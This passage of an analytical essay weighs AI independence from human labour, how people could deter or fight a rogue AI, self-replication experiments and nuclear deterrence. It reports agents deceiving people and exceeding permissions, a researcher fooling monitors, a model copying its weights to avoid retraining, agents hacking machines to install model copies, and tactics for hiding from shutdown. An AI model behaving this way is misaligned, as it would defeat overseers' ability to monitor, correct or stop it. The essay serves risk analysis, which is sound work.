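Cotra replies that companies will train AI systems on this knowledge because it is profitable to do so, and that a more intelligent system could work out the rest from textbooks and trial and error. Lee is less sure about the profit, because fabs have probably automated most routine tasks already and replacing the remaining staff might save little more than their salaries. Cotra answers that AI companies want more chips than the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can make, and that automation would let the industry build more fabs. But if a shortage of expertise limits new fabs, as Lee suspects,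 the most profitable knowledge to automate is also the hardest to collect.

### Ten years or fifty

In January 2026, Cotra wrote that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. Lee puts the chance of one within twenty years below 10 per cent. His median estimate is fifty years, and he gives a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never happens. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate in the magazine Asterisk, Cotra and Lee trace much of this gap to their disagreement about robots.

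Manufacturers already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, though these are not very useful. Cotra suspects their main weakness is software, which is improving quickly. Lee thinks their bodies are inadequate too. A human hand is full of touch sensors and can pick up a fragile object without crushing it. A human body also works for decades and heals small injuries, whereas a prototype robot might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs within days.

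Suppose manufacturers make 10,000 adequate robots this year, output grows steadily, and no robot wears out. The table shows roughly how many years it would take for the total to reach a given size.

| Robots needed | Output doubles every year | Output doubles every two years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 10 | 17 |
| 100 million | 13 | 24 |
| 1 billion | 17 | 31 |

Lee expects it to take ten to twenty years to get from a good prototype to 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable robots, which is close to the middle column. He and Cotra therefore disagree less about how fast production could grow than about whether today's robots are good enough to count as that prototype.

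Unreliable robots would not sell well enough to pay for the extra production they require. If each robot lasted a week instead of a year, manufacturers would need 52 times the output to keep the same number at work, though that is only fewer than six extra doublings. Lee expects companies to prefer simpler machines that do 95 to 99 per cent of a job, with a person nearby to carry the parts and fix breakdowns.

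Both forecasters are drawing on past mistakes. Six years before the debate, Lee reported that Starship's sidewalk delivery robots seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a great deal, but its robots are still not everywhere. Cotra has underestimated how quickly AI would improve at software. In January 2026, she guessed that by the end of the year the best model would succeed about half the time on software tasks that take a person 24 hours. Less than two months later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called this guess much too conservative. By then, METR had estimated that one new model had the same success rate on tasks that take a person about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours.

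Self-sufficiency needs both software and hardware, so AI systems will need people until the slower of the two is ready. This supports Lee's longer timeline, unless much better AI also speeds up the design of robots, as Cotra expects. She also describes a route that avoids humanoid robots, in which a superintelligence directs laboratory work until it has tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Counting robots would not reveal progress on this route, which Lee doesn't rule out but thinks might take decades to develop.

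### Needing some people

A 2025 RAND study of whether AI could cause human extinction also treated an AI system's ability to survive without people as a condition for extinction. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, who proposed the study, writes that an AI system would have to adopt extinction as an objective, control the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep running without human support. It would need to keep running because a single attack probably wouldn't kill everyone. Vermeer's team concluded that some people would probably survive even if an AI system launched all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads. The system would have to hunt down the survivors after the society that maintained its power supply had collapsed.

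This is reassuring about extinction but much less so about losing control. The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, replied that a system already in control could order some people to kill the others, or trick a few into building the weapons. It would also have no need to hurry. Cotra likewise thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep control of it while still relying on people for essential physical work.

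An AI system's dependence on people protects only the people it needs. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people sustain today's AI systems. If the number is 40 million, a system that cared only about its own upkeep would have a reason to keep only about half a per cent of the world's population alive.

AI systems that needed only 40 million people, about one in 200, could not easily kill the rest, because those 40 million need food, medicine and spare parts from everyone else. They are also scattered. Lee notes that a mine in Chile needs somebody at that mine. Vermeer calculates that a pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people. Today that would be far too few to keep AI systems running, and most of them would have the wrong skills or be in the wrong place. If AI systems ever needed only 100,000 unskilled labourers, the survivors might be enough.

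AI systems may stop needing people's skills before they stop needing their physical labour. Cotra describes workers wearing head cameras and earpieces while an AI system directs them from moment to moment. Lee thinks this could work a decade or more before robots can do everything people do at a reasonable cost, though he expects it would take tens of millions of people and hopes they would refuse. If the only engineers who understand a chip factory refused to work, production could stop. Labourers who follow instructions are much easier to replace, so workers would lose most of their power over an AI system while it still needed their physical labour. Cotra adds that once an AI system needs only thousands or hundreds of people, coerced people or willing defectors could be enough.

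An AI system could also attack before it was able to make its own chips. If it had ten years' worth of spare chips and could keep the power on, it would have ten years to learn how. But Lee estimates that restarting the fabs could take decades, which suggests that attacking now would be a bad gamble and that waiting would usually be safer.

### The balance in 2026

Early in 2026, METR examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and to private information about how they used and monitored the models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concludes that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small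 rogue deployment, but not the means to make it highly robust.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that the agents could not have hidden a sizeable deployment from an active investigation by the company, or kept it running through a high-priority effort to shut it down. They could complete some software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, but they were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent. On hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish or appear to finish. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken extreme action to gain long-term power.

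METR also had a researcher work inside Anthropic and act as a hostile model. The researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort, but would have been caught almost immediately if the monitors had also covered the researcher's notes. METR judged that doing the same would be very hard for a model, because a model plans in reasoning that the company can read.

In early 2026, then, people could still easily stop a rogue deployment once they knew about it. METR's evidence is limited because any company could have withdrawn silently, and METR left out some unflattering claims it could not firmly defend. The evidence is also old for this field. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

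Models have improved a good deal since. The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, scored 174, beating the previous record of 169. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, note that this is above the recent trend but call it just one data point.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined the pace at one company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), since October 2025 scores on Anthropic's version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Including models from all developers reduced the figure to 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.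 Outsiders cannot check that guess because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

If AI has doubled the overall pace of AI progress, it is speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that a model's capability depends on both the computing power used to train it and the efficiency of its algorithms. To double overall progress without extra computing power, researchers would have to improve algorithms two to three times as fast. Their work also depends on computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, effective labour has to rise by the square of that speed-up, or four to nine times. Good ideas also get harder to find, so Cotra roughly estimates that effective labour has to rise tenfold. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*,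 agrees that full automation of AI research now looks closer, but warns that a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress later.

Other tests from the same month had less dramatic results. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the organisation expects of an employee. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's latest results, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful. Weak judgement would matter in a conflict, where a system gets few chances to practise and nobody checks its answers. None of these tests measures progress with robots or chip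 factories, and AI systems could become far better than people at research while still relying on people for repairs.

### Dependence in the other direction

Meanwhile, people are coming to need AI. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that near-daily use has more than doubled and that the world could soon have as many as two billion AI agents if they run on cheap models.

Farming shows how two parties can each be indispensable. Output would fall to nothing without farmers to run the tractors and harvesters, and yields would probably drop by well over 90 per cent if farmers lost those machines. Cotra uses this example in a second essay in Planned Obsolescence, which sets out three thresholds for any industry. At "adequacy", machines can just barely keep the industry going without people. At "parity", losing the machines would slow it more than losing the people would. At "supremacy",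 people's involvement only hinders the work.

The example implies that people could come to depend on AI systems almost totally while those systems still depended completely on people. Mutual dependence would then be at its strongest, and both sides would have good reason to avoid a fight. But AI systems could end their dependence by building robots, whereas people would have to relearn skills and rebuild institutions they had let go.

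In Goldstein's example of the bargaining model, two sides with even odds of winning would each lose 0.1 by fighting, so each accepts any share above 0.4. Suppose that people come to rely on AI so heavily that they would lose 0.4 in a conflict, while robots have cut the AI system's loss to 0.02. People would then accept any share above 0.1, and the system would accept nothing below 0.48. The range of possible deals has grown from 0.2 to 0.42, so peace may be no less likely, but people could end up with a much smaller share. They would also find it harder to threaten a shutdown that would hurt them far more than it hurt the system.

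### Compared with the nuclear balance

The nuclear balance shifted over decades, and McNamara expected about three years' notice of some new Soviet missiles. Computing capacity is growing much faster. Bogaart and colleagues report that the computing capacity the world adds each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, quarterly additions would grow about sixteenfold in three years. Useful capacity grows faster still because chips and software are also improving. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run AI agents rose by that factor. These figures show how much more capacity an AI system could seize each year, but they don't measure the strength of a hostile side, because people own the machines.

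Speed also affects whether the two sides can make deals. Powell's model limits how far one side's chances of winning can fall between one round of bargaining and the next. If war would destroy a fifth of the prize, the limit is 25 percentage points. A fall from 50 to 10 per cent over ten years averages four points a year, which is within the limit if the two sides bargain annually. The same fall in a single year would exceed it. People could bargain more often, but only if they could see the change coming and agree on a response.

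The balance in physical industry may shift at closer to the pace of the nuclear one. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* suggests that the loop in which AI improves its own algorithms might take months, while other feedback loops might take five to twenty years. Rough parity could therefore last for some years, with AI systems ahead in research and planning and people still in control of most factories and power stations. This balance would be less secure than the nuclear one, because people would be relying on a bottleneck that companies are spending heavily to remove.

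### Signs that dependence is ending

Cotra would like someone to map every step in producing AI and track how many people each step still needs. The total matters most, because a system that needs a million people faces a very different problem from one that needs a thousand. It would also help to track how much training those people need when an AI system is directing them, since that would show when specialists were losing leverage.

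Cotra and Lee would both track how many humanoid robots manufacturers make. Cotra would also track the quality of the robots' hands, while Lee would track what the robots cost and how easily people can repair them. Lee regards humanoids as the best early warning. If robotics advanced quickly but factories bought few humanoids, people would probably still be doing the last 1 per cent of each job. Cotra would also count specialised machines, which could greatly reduce the number of people needed, even if never to zero.

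One way to test how much machines still depend on people would be to withdraw people from a power station, a mine or a chip factory for a month and measure how far output fell. The share of work that machines do is a poor guide by itself, because a chip factory that is 99 per cent automated may still stop without the 1 per cent that people do. A 100 per cent fall in output would mean complete dependence, and any smaller fall would mean that the machines had reached adequacy. Cotra has used a fall of less than 25 per cent as her threshold for full automation of AI research, and the same threshold could be used for factories.

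Companies have little reason to run such a test when machines could only just pass it, because keeping the staff would be far more productive. Cotra therefore expects a period in which robots are everywhere, people still do odd jobs throughout the industry, and nobody is sure how replaceable those people are. AI systems that ran the factories every day might work this out before people did.

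## What humans could strike at when an AI can be copied

American planners could list the cities, factories, military bases and leaders' offices they would destroy if the Soviet Union attacked. Submarines could move, but a city like Moscow stayed in place and could not be duplicated quickly. An AI system is software, and a copy works as well as the original, so anyone who wants to deter one has to work out what to destroy and why the system would mind losing it.

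| Possible target | Nearest nuclear counterpart | What destroying it would do |
|---|---|---|
| A running copy | One missile or one commander | Stop a piece of work until somebody restarts it or another copy takes over |
| The weights | A weapon design | Remove the model for good, but only if no stored copy survives |
| The compute | Cities and industry | Leave every system that used it slower and less numerous until somebody rebuilds |
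| The goal | Whatever the enemy is fighting for | Leave the system nothing to gain, if people can put the goal out of reach |

Of the four, only compute is hard to duplicate. Chips for large AI systems fill whole buildings, use a lot of power and take years to replace in quantity. Weights are more like a weapon design, which survives the bombing of the factory. One overlooked copy would be enough to bring a model back, and if the developer has published the weights, anyone can download them again.

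The forum proposal to make an AI system treasure a painting on the moon was meant to give the system a goal that people could easily destroy. Few ordinary goals can be attacked this way. If a system wanted to find prime numbers, people could destroy the computers it used to search but not the numbers themselves. If it wanted some distorted version of human welfare, people might be able to spoil its goal only by harming themselves.

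### What the loss of a copy costs

In Tan's calculation, D is the damage as valued by the attacker, so it depends on what the AI system cares about. Suppose 100 identical copies are running and people threaten to delete one. If each copy cares only about its own survival, the threatened copy could lose everything and the other 99 would lose nothing. If all of them care only about finding prime numbers and share the work equally, the deletion would reduce their output by 1 per cent.

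Suppose the output of 100 copies is worth 1,000 to them, and an attack uses resources worth 1 and has an even chance of success. If humans threaten to delete one copy, D is 10, and any prize above 12 would justify an attack. If humans threaten to destroy nine-tenths of the copies' computing power, D is 900 and the threshold rises to 902. For some goals, even the larger threat would fail. If the copies wanted to publish a secret, a single survivor could do it, and losing the other 99 would delay publication slightly at most.

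A system that resists deletion only because it has work to finish might have more reason to avoid retraining. Deleting a copy removes one system working toward its goals, whereas retraining that copy could produce one working against them. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, a study from the research group Palisade, cite a 2024 experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues with Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model. After training on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests, the model copied out its own weights in 35 to 80 per cent of trials, against 0.5 per cent in the control condition. This looks more like an attempt to protect its values than to avoid being switched off, since a retrained model would have kept running. However, the researchers had supplied both the warning and the opportunity.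 People can also retrain only the copies they hold, so a stolen copy would keep its old goals.

### Holding one AI hostage for another

Schelling's comparison of nuclear deterrence to an exchange of hostages assumes that each side values the hostages it has given. A system whose goal is to find prime numbers has no reason to care whether people delete another system whose goal is to design proteins. The deletion might even help it by freeing some chips.

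Copies of a model with identical weights can still have different goals, since a model's instructions partly determine what it pursues. An agent might also outlast its weights. *personality self replicators*, a post on the Alignment Forum, considers agents whose personalities could spread without their weights. If an agent's distinctive traits come from instructions and notes that a general-purpose model reads, the agent could move to a different model by copying a fairly small text file, and deleting the first model would accomplish little.

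People could avoid the problem of telling systems apart by threatening large data centres in general, but that would also punish systems that had behaved well. The threat might give those systems a reason to stop an attacker if they could. If they could not, they would lose their computing power whatever they did, so the threat would give them no reason to hold back. They might do better to move copies somewhere safer as soon as a conflict looked likely, or to join the attack.

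### Whether AI systems can copy themselves

All this would matter less if AI systems could not set up copies without help, and in 2025 they mostly could not. *RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues), a set of tests from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), divided self-replication into 86 tasks in 20 families, covering obtaining money and computing power, getting weights out of a company, installing them elsewhere and keeping them running. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of the 20 families, and on nine when only the hardest versions were counted.

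Those scores are less impressive than they sound, because a model with only about a 7 per cent chance of success on each try has an even chance of succeeding at least once in ten, if the tries are independent. Black and colleagues concluded that the models posed no credible threat of self-replication but were improving quickly. AISI cautioned that a model that can do every part might still fail to do them all in sequence.

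Palisade tested the sequence in May 2026 by telling AI agents to break into a particular machine, copy a model onto it and get the copy working. Each machine had one deliberate weakness and none of the extra defences that a real company would use. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests. The table leaves out runs in which the model refused.

| Model | What it tried to install | Took full control of the machine | Copied the weights | Got a copy working |
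|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | A Qwen model | 36 of 36 | 8 of 36 | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | A Qwen model | 37 of 37 | 32 of 37 | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | A Qwen model | 35 of 36 | 35 of 36 | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 28 of 48 | 27 of 48 | 16 of 48 (33%) |

The Claude models had no access to their own weights, so they installed one of Alibaba's Qwen models, which anyone can download. This means Opus 4.6 did not replicate itself. But for a system that acted only to achieve its goal, a weaker model with the right instructions might be an adequate substitute.

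The break-in was easy enough that even Opus 4 managed it every time. Nearly all the improvement came in moving a very large file and getting the model to run on the other machine. The rise from 6 to 81 per cent is good evidence that models have become better at setting up copies, but we can infer almost nothing from it about how they would fare against a well-defended machine.

Air and colleagues also gave Qwen3.6-27B a single instruction that led it to spread across rented machines, from Canada to the United States, Finland and India. Each copy set up the next and passed on the original instruction. The three steps took 2 hours 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes each.

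At that pace, a population that doubled with every step would pass a million copies in less than a day, but in practice it would run out of suitable machines first. The researchers had given the agent its target. They think the main obstacle outside a laboratory would be finding servers that are easy to break into and have powerful enough chips.

Outside experts made similar objections in the Live Science article *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. Antoine Casanova-Mazet of HIM Business School called the result "more a worm with a planner attached". A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer. Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence thought a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos could not feasibly copy itself, because it needs so much hardware. Moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would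 also look suspicious.

Air and colleagues reply that large transfers are routine in places that work on AI. The biggest Qwen model they used takes up about 119 gigabytes. They add that a typical company needs ten days to detect an intrusion, whereas each copy took 30 to 60 minutes. This answer is fair for a busy AI data centre but weaker for an office network where nobody normally moves model weights.

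The agents tried to spread because the researchers had told them to, not on their own initiative. According to Air and colleagues, AISI saw no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations, even as the measured success rate rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025.

### Copies on household devices

In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) of Anthropic split a Google model with 26 billion parameters across 15 Android television boxes, which they bought for about $55 each. No box had enough memory for the whole model, but together the boxes could run it.

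The pair then built an isolated network of eight cloud computers that imitated Android devices, and put an AI worm on one of them. GLM-5.2, a larger model whose weights the Chinese company Z.ai has published, reached all eight in four of five trials. 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese news report, says GLM-5.2 reached seven in the remaining trial. The report also says that it installed a much smaller Llama model with 8 billion parameters, so GLM-5.2, like Opus 4.6, was spreading something other than itself.

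Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the separate steps but made mistakes when they had to do them in sequence. One with 9 billion parameters got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Notes left by earlier attempts helped considerably. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports that success at the setup task rose from 45 per cent in the first generation to as much as 84 per cent in later ones. Zhou and Freeman estimated that, at the historical rate of improvement, small models would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026.

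Nolan quotes a complaint from Gregory Kurtzer, chief executive of the software company CIQ, that the researchers' own software had launched the AI programs, that the programs had instructions to spread, and that the target machines did not require a password. Zhou and Freeman accept much of this. Saxton (2026) notes in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* that they treat the results as an upper bound because they had left access open, and that they write, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". Kurtzer's objection counts against the claim that such a worm could spread today, but less against the forecast, which depends mainly on small models continuing to improve.

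### Surviving and staying strong

Even a successful worm of this kind would run very slowly. The 15 television boxes produced 0.39 tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) a second. An agent can easily use a million tokens on a long task, which would take the boxes about a month. A real worm might be even slower, because these boxes shared one local network and infected boxes would usually be in different homes.

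According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices*, criminals have already infected more than two million devices, mostly cheap television boxes, with malware called Kimwolf. Two million boxes in groups of 15 could run about 133,000 copies of the 26-billion-parameter model. Together, the boxes would have roughly the computing power of 40 Nvidia H100s, a common data-centre chip. The largest data centres have more than 100,000 AI chips.

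The copies would also spread slowly. Zhou and Freeman expect the number of infected devices to take days to double. If it doubled every three days, going from one device to two million would take about nine weeks. Meanwhile, internet providers could look for large files passing between devices that do not normally communicate.

The most capable models would be even harder to run on such a network. Nolan reports that some may have more than 5 trillion parameters, so they have to run in data centres. If each television box held as many parameters as it did with Google's model, one copy would need nearly 2,900 boxes, and the whole Kimwolf network could hold only about 700 copies. A single cheap device can run only a very small model. Saxton put a model with a billion parameters on his home-automation computer and gave it a list of three devices it could control. The model tried to switch on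 a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist.

A hostile system would have better options than television boxes, such as hidden clusters of AI chips. According to Longterm Wiki's summary, METR judged in 2024 that authorities would probably find it impractical to locate and shut down such clusters if the agents running them were as good as cybersecurity experts. METR's researchers disagreed about whether rogue agents would reach a dangerous scale, which they put at more than 10,000 H100s. On Stanciuc's figures, matching that would take 500 million household devices. Agents that can rent or seize servers could reach that scale more easily, and better algorithms will have reduced the number of chips needed for a given ability since 2024.

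People would therefore struggle to destroy every copy of a system that had spread, but deterrence does not require that, just as McNamara's threshold did not require killing every Soviet citizen. A system searching for primes on 100,000 chips would lose 99.96 per cent of its output if it could keep only the equivalent of 40. Losing the large data centres could matter a great deal to a system with that kind of goal, even if some copy was certain to survive.

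A patient system might still consider the loss of data centres small, since people would probably want to rebuild them. A copy that survived on a few thousand devices could wait for that, even if it took twenty years. But it would be relying on people to rebuild without taking better precautions against whatever had attacked them.

Data centres also become less valuable targets as small models improve. Systems in large data centres will presumably remain more capable than those on household devices, but an attacker needs only an AI good enough to do harm. If a few thousand television boxes could one day run a system able to design a dangerous virus, destroying every large data centre would not remove that danger, and the surviving copies would have little left to lose.

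## Whether humans could strike back, and what it would cost them

A threat to an AI system's data centres is only useful if people could carry it out after the system had attacked. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND paper, Vermeer (2025) examined three ways of fighting back: high-altitude nuclear explosions that damage electronics, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI sent to fight the rogue AI. All three might work worldwide, and the United States could conceivably try them alone and at short notice. Vermeer assumes the rogue AI can already run without human maintainers. The paper is about defeating such a system and deliberately leaves out deterrence.

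### Nuclear explosions at high altitude

Radiation from a nuclear explosion high above the ground knocks electrons out of air molecules, and their sudden movement produces an electromagnetic pulse. The fastest part of the pulse induces high voltages in anything that conducts electricity. At its peak of about 50,000 volts per metre, it could put 500 volts across a conductor one centimetre long, which may be enough to destroy small components. Longer wires pick up more of the energy. Above a certain size, a bigger bomb doesn't raise the peak.

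The electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear bomb reaches full strength on the ground only if the bomb explodes less than about 100 kilometres up. It then covers more than a million square kilometres, but most of that area gets less than half the peak strength. Only about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Iceland, gets more than three-quarters of it. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States at that strength would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. The atmosphere would need time to recover between explosions, and how much time is unknown. Nobody has tried anything on this scale. Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* gives a 1962 test as a precedent, but in that test the United States set off a single 1.45-megaton bomb, about 400 kilometres up.

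According to Vermeer, attacking an AI system with a nuclear electromagnetic pulse would be workable only if four assumptions held. The pulse would have to do enough damage, which nobody can know without setting one off. There would have to be enough suitable weapons, and missiles to carry them. The attack would have to harm the AI system's plans more than it harmed people's efforts to survive. Other nuclear powers would have to not launch a massive counterattack. Vermeer thinks it may be extremely unlikely that all four would hold, especially if the attack had to be global.

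The pulse might also damage the wrong things. A metal-sided building without windows cuts the field to about a tenth, so the same one-centimetre conductor would pick up 50 volts inside it instead of 500. Large data centres may be especially well shielded, and many have their own generators. Power lines are much more exposed because they are long, and homes and hospitals depend on them. The pulse could therefore black out a country while leaving many of the targeted data centres running. If people knew which data centres the system was using, they would do better to cut the power to those sites.

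### Cutting connections and sending AI against AI

Humans could try to stop a rogue AI from spreading and coordinating its copies by shutting down the internet. One method would be for all the largest backbone companies to simultaneously withdraw the announcements that show other networks which addresses they can reach. This would make nearly the whole internet unreachable. But most of those companies are probably outside the United States, and monitoring systems might automatically undo the change.

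Vermeer thinks it might be easier to attack the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses. It depends on 13 root servers run by 12 organisations, nine based in the United States and one each in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Stored copies of the directory would keep many lookups working for about a day after the root servers went down. More importantly, an AI system could use the numerical addresses directly. People rely on the names far more than software does, so the attack would probably inconvenience people more than the AI.

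Physical disconnection would be harder to get round. There are more than a thousand busy exchange points, where networks pass traffic to each other, and more than 600 submarine cables in use or planned, which is too many to cut in time. Disabling the 10 to 20 biggest exchanges and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, though satellites and private cables would still carry some. None of these methods would remove the AI from the machines it was already on, so people would have to hunt it down afterwards without the internet to help them organise.

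Other AI systems might carry out that hunt. Vermeer describes "digital vermin" that would copy themselves from machine to machine and use up the computing power the rogue AI needed, and a "hunter/killer AI" that would find the rogue AI and delete it. These seem more likely to work than the other options but are highly speculative. A hunter restricted enough to stay under human control might be too restricted to win. Its advantage would be computing power. Access to whole data centres could give it an enormous advantage over a rogue AI running on hacked devices such as television boxes, but it would lose that advantage if the rogue AI had taken over the data centres.

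Vermeer draws three conclusions. Existing tools are unlikely to work reliably against a rogue AI that has spread around the world. Governments should plan and coordinate before a crisis, because acting alone at short notice would be risky and probably insufficient. And preventing such a crisis is critical, since there may be no good remedy.

An unreliable weapon can still deter. Suppose an AI system thinks people would have a 30 per cent chance of crippling it if it attacked. In Tan's calculation, with D = 100 and I = 1 as before, the prize would have to exceed 44 to justify attacking. If the system put the chance at only 1 per cent, a prize of just over 2 would be enough. The tools Vermeer doubts could therefore still work as threats, provided the system believes people would use them.

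### Containment as a deterrent

Gruetzemacher starts from what an AI system needs and asks which of those things people could take away. The framework lists five kinds of infrastructure: data centres, networks, autonomous robots, factories, and power generation and distribution. A system would need all five to operate globally, though some of them might be enough for it to survive in one region.

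| Class of response | Measures against a hostile system | Likely harm to people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring, isolating the system at a single site, sending other AI against it | Mostly local |
| 1 | Shutting down groups of data centres, parts of the network and robots | Severe economic damage and broken supply chains |
| 2 | Emergency shutdown of power and production | Disrupted food, water and medical supplies for billions |

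After containing the system, people would have to eliminate it before restoring anything. Otherwise, Gruetzemacher warns, a system that had hidden its weights in pieces across household devices could leave behind a small program to monitor the news. Once people relaxed, the program could reassemble the system, which would then know why its first attempt had failed.

Authorities would move up a class only when the incident did about as much damage as their response would. This rule limits needless harm, but a system that knew the rule could try to keep each of its steps just below the threshold. The forum essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes how a state with much better AI might similarly wear down a nuclear rival through demands that were each too small to justify a nuclear war.

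Gruetzemacher mainly recommends two kinds of resilience. The first closes off ways an AI system could take control permanently. For example, robots could stop working unless equipment under human control regularly renewed their authorisation, and power stations could have a physical off-switch that no software could override. The second prepares people to survive their own countermeasures, with reserves of food and medicine and backup power.

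Both kinds are supposed to deter. The first makes a takeover harder to plan. The second makes the threat of a shutdown more believable, because leaders may refuse to order a shutdown they expect to kill millions. Tan's calculation can show how much each might add to deterrence. Suppose a system has an even chance of succeeding, a Class 2 shutdown would lower its payoff by 100, and it thinks leaders are only 10 per cent likely to order one.

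| What changes | Prize needed to justify an attack |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 |
| Reserves make leaders 80 per cent likely to order a shutdown | 82 |
| Better defences cut the system's chance of success to 10 per cent | 100 |
| Both | 730 |

This framework relies mostly on deterrence by denial. A robot that stops working without authorisation blocks an attack whether or not the AI system minds losing the robot, and even a shutdown mainly serves to halt the attack. The framework also punishes the system by taking away computing power it wanted for its own purposes. But a system that had already attacked would gain nothing by stopping, because people would keep each measure in place until they had eliminated the system.

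Denial also has limits. Class 1 measures work only if the system depends on machines the authorities can reach, which would not be true of a system that had moved into consumer devices. Gruetzemacher does not cover how people would detect an attack. He also acknowledges that stopping a system spread across many countries would require either international cooperation or violating other countries' sovereignty.

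### Whether nuclear forces would survive

Nuclear weapons are humans' best-protected means of retaliation. Since 2025, security writers have debated whether a state with advanced AI could disarm a nuclear rival, and much of that debate also applies to an AI system acting on its own behalf.

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that by the mid-2030s a state might be able to attack a nuclear power without suffering nuclear retaliation. The attacker would have to stop the victim from launching on warning, destroy its submarines, mobile launchers and silos, shoot down any missiles that survived, and overcome the taboo against using nuclear weapons. Pimpale thinks cost is the main reason no state has achieved this, and expects AI to cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold by doing most of the engineering. Radar satellites could then look for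 the faint wakes moving submarines sometimes leave on the surface. Satellites with lasers could find even stationary submarines down to 200 metres in clear weather, and underwater drones could follow the submarines.

*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a hypothetical "transparent ocean" in which submarines could no longer hide. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan warns that AI able to find submarines reliably could make a state less confident that it could retaliate.

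Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, argued by contrast in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours that nuclear submarines and mobile launchers are hard to find. A searcher has to cover tens of millions of square miles of noisy ocean, and seawater blocks radar. Each submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so a first strike could fail if it missed one. Defenders also have cheap ways to add doubt, such as playing recordings of submarine noise underwater or hanging netting over the roads that mobile launchers use. RAND's Edward Geist goes further, arguing that AI could be a "fog of war machine" that makes deception more effective, according to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*.

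An attacker would have to find every submarine, which is a severe requirement. Suppose ten are at sea and AI gives the attacker a 95 per cent chance of destroying each. If those chances are independent, the attacker has only a 60 per cent chance of destroying all ten. The chances might not be independent, since a new sensor that could find one submarine might find them all. The US Navy was often good at tracking Soviet submarines from the 1960s to the 1980s, but Winter-Levy says it was never good enough to make a disarming strike possible.

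Missile defence looks even harder. Winter-Levy says a system that might stop North Korea's long-range missiles could cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years. Even if AI cut that cost tenfold, the system would cost $350 billion and still could not stop an arsenal the size of Russia's.

The best reason to doubt this reassurance is speed. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that very fast progress in AI could leave defenders exposed for periods before they adapt. In *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), who work at Los Alamos National Laboratory, point out that nuclear forces change slowly. Construction of the first American Columbia-class submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade. They propose preparing a wide variety of weapons without shared weaknesses, although this could start an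 arms race. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* is less hopeful, concluding that nuclear weapons mostly give a country time, which it will not be able to use well without good AI of its own.

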